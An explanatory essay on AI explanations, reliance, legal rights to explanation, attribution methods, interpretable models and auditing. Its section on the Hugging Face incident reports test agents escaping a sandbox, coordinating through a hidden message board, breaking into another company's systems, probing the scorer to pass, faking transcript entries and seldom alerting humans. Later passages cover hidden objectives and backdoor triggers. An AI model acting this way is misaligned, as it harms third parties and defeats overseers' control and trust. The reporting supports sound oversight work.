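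A high failure rate matters less if someone catches the failures. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque camera system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard looks at the footage, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same system controlled a gun, there might be nobody able to stop it. They add that a human supervisor isn't always a safeguard, because she may lack the time or knowledge to intervene, or may defer to the machine.

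Explanations are supposed to show the supervisor when the system has gone wrong, but older research was discouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Another analysis it cites found that AI advice helped people but that adding explanations didn't help them further.

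Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's advice from the effect of its explanation, and found that the explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which the task was to find the missing piece of a pattern. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer after each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's answer and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

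Cohen and colleagues then ran two larger experiments, one with 100 people on similar puzzles and one with 80 people on logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of support. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and measured how often people followed correct advice and how often they replaced wrong advice with the right answer:

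| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Logic questions | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
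| Logic questions | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The differences on the visual puzzles weren't statistically significant. On the logic questions, AI-written explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%. This is a real benefit, although the groups were small and even the best one failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

A likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against its wording. Consistent with this, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%.

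People do less well when they can see only that the AI appears confident. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people also saw the system's result for each source separately. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was correct. People still followed the advice more when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but they also did so by making people follow the advice more. Because the advice was right three times out of four, following it more could improve people's accuracy without making them any better at spotting the system's mistakes.

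Experience with AI may affect how well people judge when to rely on it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When shown a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Experienced people were somewhat more discerning and switched less often, 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

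Explanations don't always raise confidence, either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, whose average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict, and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty. The safest reading of these experiments is that an explanation helps when it gives people something they can check. Otherwise it may have no effect, or may persuade them of both right and wrong answers.

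### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it was relying mainly on a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

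OpenAI already had evidence that the sandbox leaked. According to its technical report, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board in May, and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents communicating through the board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

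The next day agents set up a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the day after. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the report showed that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the board or grasp its importance at the time.

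Nobody had to look inside a neural network to notice any of these signs. A reliabilist would have judged this sandbox by its record, and by July the record was bad. Better interpretability might have helped in other ways, but OpenAI's own staff had enough evidence to conclude that relying on the sandbox was unwarranted.

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could reconstruct who had told whom what, and roughly when. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about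 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in public use.

The incident also shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail. Once one agent reported a way in, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and followed. More than 90% of the 533 agents previously active on the board took part. Testing each agent alone would have given little indication of this.

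OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that nobody could complete as intended. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

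Accounts of the motive differ. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI gave much the same account in its report. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

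The two accounts are more similar than they appear. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60% of the sample, and solutions for about 30%. However, an AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

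That model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators needed it because the transcripts were far too long to read. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Many transcripts were missing some activity.

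The agents may not have acted for the reasons they wrote down, since a model's written reasoning isn't always faithful. For example, the agents were willing to help one another, sometimes even when this set back their own task, and many wrote about helping their "peers". OpenAI thinks the agents got into the habit of improvising ways to communicate because training rewarded models for working together through an approved tool. It also found that training had rewarded some agents for getting around obstacles by unintended means. Both explanations could be true, and the transcripts alone can't show how much each contributed.

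By agreement, the outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The obvious way to learn which reasons mattered would be to run the agents again with one detail changed, such as a task they could complete or an empty message board. The investigators couldn't do that with the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

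## Can people get a meaningful explanation of a decision AI made about them?

A lender that turns somebody down can rerun the same model on the same application with one detail changed and see how the result changes, which the investigators of the Hugging Face incident couldn't do. Some explanation of a refused loan is therefore nearly always possible. Whether the applicant gets a good one depends on what the law requires the lender to tell her and on whether the lender's method identifies the right reasons.

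Suppose the applicant has a high income and a large debt. The lender's model gives her a score of 40, and approval requires at least 50. Someone with a typical income and debt would have scored exactly 50. She asks why the lender refused her.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

If she lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A lender may still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the applicant's explicit consent. When the lender relies on the contract or her consent, she can insist on a human review, give her side and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

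Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this added up to a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and isn't binding by itself. There was also a practical gap, because often a credit agency calculates a score and a lender acts on it. The agency could claim that it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract.

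The CJEU turned to the explanation itself in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed also suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation didn't fit the decision.

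An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU did not adopt his list, but it held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result. Providing a complex formula or a description of every step doesn't satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the calculation, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. In a case like CK's, the Court thought it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

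A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. It has to give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), this requirement rules out national laws like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

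The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) repeats a 2017 criticism that legal rights to explanation are weak because they don't require faithfulness. This criticism looks less fair after the ruling. But CK would still struggle to tell a faithful account from an invented one, since the details she would need may go only to the authority or the court.

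Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right, covering decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. It applies even when a member of staff makes the final decision, and such decisions can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. High-risk uses under the Act include assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the main duties for this group of high-risk systems to December 2027. Because the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, it is doubtful whether our applicant could rely on it before then.

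### The reasons on an American refusal letter

In 1976, long before lenders used neural networks, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The requirement applies to every refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. According to Warren Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, a lender must respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and a refusal letter must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

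Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not let a lender explain a refusal only by saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The lender must give the principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually considered. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (July 2026) applied this to a mortgage applicant who had a steady income but could not show that he was allowed to live or work in the country. The bank had refused him because it could not tell whether his income would continue. The journal advised the bank not to write "insufficient income", since his current income was sufficient, and to use a phrase about the stability of his income instead.

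This duty requires the reasons to be accurate but not very detailed. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Our applicant might receive a letter that lists "amount of debt" without stating how much debt would have been acceptable. She could still use the letter to catch some mistakes, such as a loan counted as debt after she had repaid it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. The CFPB added in a note that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to tick reasons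 on the Bureau's sample form unless they were the real ones.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). The Federal Register notice (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The Bureau gives general reasons, mainly that it wants to reduce the burden on companies and does not need guidance for enforcement that it is cutting back. It also objects that many guidance documents went beyond the law, but does not say this about these two in particular. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) refers to a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same content as the 2022 one. This is unconfirmed, and the number may be a mistake.

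The duty still applies after the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The Bureau has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026 according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. The main changes described in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* don't affect the reasons notice, but they remove liability for disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a disadvantage. An explanation that exposed such a rule would therefore be less useful to an applicant than before, at least under Regulation B. Applicants also have less reason to expect the Bureau to pursue a lender that gives them false reasons, though state authorities and other federal agencies may still act.

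Some states are going further. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to tell a customer when they used AI in a decision affecting her, show her all the data used to deny her a loan, and let her correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the new rules also cover companies that manage existing loans or collect debts. Seeing the data helps a customer whose file contains an error more than one whose data are correct and who wants to know why they led to a refusal.

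### A simple model of a small neighbourhood

None of these laws prescribes a method for finding the reasons. One common method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs the lender's model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original. It then looks for the numbers a, b and c that make a simple sum imitate the model as closely as possible in that neighbourhood:

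```
score = a + b*(income) + c*(debt), approximately
```

The numbers b and c are the explanation. If c is large and negative, debt lowered the score. The lender's model can be complex, as long as a simple sum approximates it well near this one application, much as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. LIME relies on this local approximation.

Ribeiro and his co-authors showed that LIME's explanations can expose a bad model. They deliberately trained a flawed image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it, and showed its results to 27 graduate students. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped, but this flaw was unusually easy to see once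 it was pointed out.

### "Had your debt been lower"

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the outcome. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using these explanations for automated decisions, partly because a company can provide them without revealing its formula. The lender searches for the smallest change to the application that would raise the score to 50. For our applicant, the explanation might be, "Had your debt been typical, you would have scored 60 and we would have approved the loan."

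This is close to what the CJEU suggested for CK. It also has an advantage over LIME because it doesn't rely on an approximation of the model. The lender runs the altered application through the actual model to get the score, and a regulator can repeat the test.

But there are usually many such statements. A model with 20 factors might have approved her if she had owed less, lived longer at her address, or been ten years older. All of these could be true, and the lender could choose to tell her the one that is easiest to act on or the one least likely to lead to a complaint. A counterfactual also holds everything else fixed, but she may have to empty her savings account to pay off her debt. And it describes the model as it was on the day of the refusal. If the lender retrains the model while she is repaying the debt, she may do exactly what the letter described and still not get the loan.

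### Sharing out the score

Shapley values give each factor a share of the score. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide winnings fairly among players who had worked together. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea to machine learning in 2017 with a widely used method called SHAP.

To apply it, the lender needs to know what score the model gives when it uses only some of the facts about the applicant, with typical values in place of the rest.

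| Facts the model uses | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither her income nor her debt | 50 |
| Her income only | 60 |
| Her debt only | 45 |
| Both | 40 |

The lender then adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the score changes at each step. A fact's Shapley value is the average change in the score from adding it.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
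| Income, then debt | +10 | −20 |
| Debt, then income | −5 | −5 |
| Average | +2.5 | −12.5 |

The two averages add up to −10, the difference between a typical applicant's 50 and her 40. Shapley values always account for the whole difference, which is a large part of their appeal.

Anyone who read these two numbers would conclude that her income had helped her slightly, but it lowered her score. With the same debt and a typical income, she would have scored 45 instead of 40, perhaps because high earners with large debts defaulted unusually often in the lender's data. Her income doesn't change the score by 2.5 in either order. It raises the score by 10 when considered alone and lowers it by 5 once the model has taken her debt into account.

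A more careful report would list the effect of the combination separately. Income alone adds 10, debt alone subtracts 5, and having both subtracts another 15. That describes the model perfectly, but the work grows quickly as factors are added. With 20 factors, there are 190 pairs, plus all the larger groups, and more than a million possible sets of facts to run through the model. SHAP therefore usually works from a sample or uses shortcuts, and it reports one number per factor.

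### When the methods disagree

The same four scores can show how much an explanation depends on the method. A simplified version of LIME gives her actual application a weight of 1, each case that differs from it in one fact a weight of 1/4, and the case that differs in both a weight of 1/16. The best-fitting sum then gives income −2 and debt −17. If all four cases have equal weight, it gives +2.5 and −12.5, the same as the Shapley values. So for the same model and the same applicant, income appears to have hurt or helped her depending on how narrowly someone defines "nearby".

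In this example, every method agrees that debt was the main problem, so a letter that named only debt would be accurate. Real models have many more factors, and changing the method could easily change which ones rank highest. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often came across explanations that disagreed. There was no accepted way to resolve the disagreements, so people tended to use rules of thumb or the method they liked best.

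An explanation can also miss the true cause of a decision. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues deliberately built models that discriminated, including one that judged 1,000 German loan applicants by gender. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered applications, many of them unlike any real person's, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. The researchers made their models detect these unlikely combinations and apply a harmless rule to them. The explanations then tended to rank a harmless factor as most important, while the models still discriminated against real applicants. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP, and it requires a dishonest lender. An auditor could probably catch it by comparing real applications that differed only in gender, but that would test the model's decisions directly rather than rely on its explanations.

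Honest lenders can also give unreliable explanations. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for fairly flexible models, a class of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some basic tasks, such as telling whether a small increase in a factor would raise or lower the output. The +2.5 for income is a small example of the same failure. A Shapley value measures a factor's fair share of the difference, but applicants mostly want to know something else.

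Leonelli goes further, arguing that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the output, and that nearly identical inputs can receive very different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. Much of this seems right for LIME, but it is too sweeping as a criticism of counterfactuals. "With a typical debt you would have scored 60" is a fact about the lender's own model, not an approximation of it, though the fact is narrow and the lender may have picked it for convenience.

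### Rudin's case for models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks it is a mistake to rely on separate explanations of black box models when the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that matched the model in every case would make the original model unnecessary. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it doesn't know which kind of case hers is. Rudin recommends using a model simple enough to understand without a separate explanation.

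Her best-known example predicts whether somebody will be arrested again within two years. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and produced this list of rules:

```
if age is 18 to 20 and sex is male:            predict arrest
else if age is 21 to 23 and 2 to 3 priors:     predict arrest
else if more than 3 priors:                    predict arrest
else:                                          predict no arrest
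```

"Priors" are previous offences. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 130 factors. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) similarly reached 66.8% accuracy on data from the same county using only age and the number of previous convictions, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS.

The list can be unfair even though it is readable. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no criminal record will be arrested, and it is based on arrest data, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. But a defendant can see this rule, and a judge can reject it. Rudin contrasts this with the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was denied parole after someone entered one of his COMPAS answers wrongly. He found the error but could not show how much difference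 it had made. Publishing the formula would have helped him, so his problem was secrecy, which is not the main obstacle with a neural network.

Pneumonia care provides the standard example of a danger that was found only because a model was readable. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model produced a set of rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, though, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the model might have sent these patients home instead.

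The most accurate model in that project was a neural network. The researchers decided not to use it on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern and could have learned others that nobody had noticed. This is a difficult case for the view that a good track record is enough, because testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Asthma patients in those records really did die less often. Finding the problem took a doctor who could read the rule and knew something that wasn't in the data. The pattern would have become dangerous only when doctors began using the predictions to decide whom to treat.

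### Does readability cost accuracy?

People often assume that a readable model must be less accurate, and the pneumonia project seemed to confirm this. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, a simple readable method, scored 0.77.

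In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and a newer kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each factor, and from some pairs of factors, and draws each contribution as a graph that a doctor can inspect. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a hard-to-read method that combines many decision trees. The new model also treated asthma as protective, but doctors could see the asthma term and correct it. The 1990s and 2015 figures aren't strictly comparable, since the set-ups differed. Still, the apparent loss of accuracy from readability in the 1990s seems to have come mostly from using one particular readable method.

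Credit scoring looks similar. In 2018 the American scoring company FICO held a competition in which teams had to build a black box from real credit histories and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. She and Joanna Radin later wrote that the difference in accuracy between neural networks and simpler statistical models on these data was less than 1%, within the margin of error. This is probably the most relevant result in the debate for our applicant, because it suggests the lender may not have needed a black box.

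These examples favour Rudin for two reasons. In each, the data come as a table whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. The outcomes are also hard to predict, especially recidivism, where every method reaches only around 66% and a complicated model therefore has little advantage. A single pixel or letter, by contrast, means almost nothing, so a model of images or text has to build its own features from millions of them. Rudin's group has tried to make image models more readable by having them compare parts of a picture with examples from training. In a test on bird species, this lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points, though combining several such models made up the loss. These models still rely on a neural network to determine which parts look alike.

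Readable models are not necessarily less accurate, but there is no guarantee that an equally accurate one exists for a given task. It makes sense to build both kinds and compare them. If the readable model does as well, it's hard to see what justifies using an opaque one to decide about people's loans or liberty. Lenders do have commercial reasons to prefer the opaque one, since a readable model is easier for competitors to copy and applicants may learn to game it. Rudin responds to the second worry by arguing that gaming is harmless if the factors are well chosen, since an applicant who games a debt rule by paying off her debts has become a better risk.

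### Have language models removed the choice?

Leonelli accepts much of Rudin's criticism but thinks events have overtaken her solution. She was writing when an organisation could still choose between a readable model and a black box. Now language models are part of the basic equipment of public offices, hospitals and law firms, and as he puts it, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." (LLM stands for large language model.)

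An organisation can use a language model for tasks such as summarising documents without letting it make decisions about people. A lender, for example, can have one read payslips and bank statements and fill in the applicant's income and debts. A readable scoring model then uses those figures to make the decision. The language model is still a black box, but its output is a short form that the applicant can check.

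Leonelli's own proposal, the Glassbox Framework, is a more elaborate version of this. Experts first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the relevant factors with probabilities for how each depends on the others. In his example about eligibility for benefits, the factors include employment, income, residency and contributions. A language model reads the claimant's documents and suggests a value for each factor. The Bayesian network checks whether the values fit together, sends doubtful ones back to be rechecked, and calculates the result. A further step puts the result into ordinary language. A claimant who disagrees can challenge a particular value or a link that the experts drew between factors.

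If this works, the choice Rudin described is still open for the decision itself, which weakens Leonelli's claim that it has closed. But he illustrates his design with a worked scenario, no one has tested it on claimants, and he is frank about what is missing. The hardest part is translating documents into the network's fixed categories. A freelance translator with two clients and a part-time teaching job doesn't fit neatly under "employed" or "unemployed", and the language model's choice between them could settle her claim before the readable part of the system begins its work. No one yet knows how to convert a language model's output into probabilities the network can use properly, or when the two should stop sending questions back and forth.

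Asking a language model to make the whole decision and write the refusal letter would be much worse. The letter would be fluent and its reasons sensible, but models often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning, so the lender would have no good grounds for telling a court that the letter described the principles "actually applied". If the language model only reads the payslip and enters €2,400 instead of €4,200, the applicant can point to the mistake and ask the lender to run the score again, and nobody has to find out why the model misread it.

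## How can governments regulate models that their makers do not fully understand?

A lift inspector works from a standard that sets how much load a cable must hold. She checks the cable against the drawings, and if it later snaps, investigators look for whoever chose the wrong cable or skipped the maintenance. The standard, the inspection and the investigation all rely on somebody knowing what each part does and how strong it has to be.

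A large neural network makes each of these steps harder. Lawmakers can require that a model not deceive its users, but nobody can measure compliance the way engineers measure a cable's breaking load. An inspector who reads the weights learns almost nothing about whether the model complies. After an accident, the developer may be able to show that it followed every accepted practice, and nobody can identify a parameter that it should have set differently.

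Governments have regulated companies and their procedures more than the models' reasoning. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes this as a shift from explanations to audits, certificates and disclosure, and compares it with drug regulation. Drug agencies required trials, approval in phases, monitoring after sale and compensation for the injured, but never insisted on knowing exactly how a medicine works. These tools are useful, but drug agencies can also keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. None of the laws on general-purpose models discussed below requires a developer to get approval before release.

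Governments can enforce many rules without knowing how a model works internally. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An investigator can establish a breach from what the system produces. Regulators can also check whether a developer protects its weights from theft, tests its models, keeps records and reports incidents. Good records let a developer search for past incidents without being able to explain the network. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other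 organisations' systems.

### What auditors can learn at each level of access

When a law relies on tests, it matters a great deal what the tester can use. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished these levels:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send inputs and read outputs | That a failure exists, once she finds an input that triggers it |
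| Limited internal data ("grey-box") | Also see, for instance, the probabilities behind each output | The same, but with better-aimed searches |
| Weights and activations ("white-box") | Use probes, calculate which inputs will cause failures, train the model further | What the model represents, which abilities it has hidden, and some evidence that a failure is absent |
| Training data, code and company records ("outside-the-box") | Read how the company built, tested and used the model | Where a problem came from, and whether the company's own checks were sound |

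Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when it reads a particular three-word sequence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possible sequences. An auditor who can only send queries, and tries a million a day, would need about 2,700 years to test them all. If she also has the model's weights, she can calculate which small changes to the input make the bad output more likely, and use them to guide her search. She might still miss the phrase, because the calculation may not help until most of it is in place. But Casper and colleagues report that such searches find failures people would rarely find by chance, including ones triggered by strings that look like gibberish. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using models with published weights.

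An auditor with access to the weights can also train the model further. Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and training on a small number of harmful examples may bring it back. An auditor can use this method to test a developer's claim that its model can't help with a dangerous task. The result matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or if thieves might steal them.

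Casper and colleagues also think internal access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Queries can only produce examples in which it didn't. With access to the model's activations, an auditor can train a probe to detect whether they encode the user's politics. If the probe fails, the model probably can't be adjusting its answers to those politics. This is stronger evidence than queries provide, though the probe may also fail because it is too weak to detect the information.

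*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because queries give concrete evidence about the actual system. This is compatible with Casper's view that query access alone isn't enough. However, the paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for current models, because their behaviour can depend on whether they recognise a test and on the surrounding instructions and software. Auditors therefore need to report which set-up they tested.

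Anthropic's experiment with a model trained to have a hidden objective is still the best direct comparison of different levels of auditor access. Only the teams with both the model's weights and its training data found the objective, which is a reason to give auditors both.

Company records and staff can also help. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). For a later review, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR has also judged whether it agrees with the company's stated reasons for removing text (its criteria are in METR, 2026). Readers still can't see the missing passages, but they learn whether an outsider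 who has read them thinks the company was right to withhold them.

Developers have legitimate worries that giving auditors deep access will leak their models. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on site. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms.

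### Models the public never uses

Auditors can't ask for access to a model they don't know exists. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (October 2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the governance researcher Charlotte Stix warned that companies' internal, often private, development of AI is a serious threat to society. Developers may use a model internally long before its release, or never release it. Customers, journalists and academics find many of the faults in public models, but they can't examine unreleased ones. Developers have also had the least time to study their newest models.

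Outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could already have tampered with its successor during internal use, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess from the model alone. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion. However, the attack on Hugging Face supports it, since most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model.

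Secrecy also makes it harder for regulators to check claims that a model's behavior can't be explained. A developer that says "we don't know why the model did that" may be telling the truth, but a regulator who can't see the training records can't tell whether nobody knows the answer or the company would rather not give it.

### What the laws let outsiders inspect

The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers of inspection than the main American state laws do. The position in December 2026 is:

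| Law | Timetable | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | National authorities can see documentation and training data, and sometimes source code |
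| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public can read safety frameworks and model reports; the state receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
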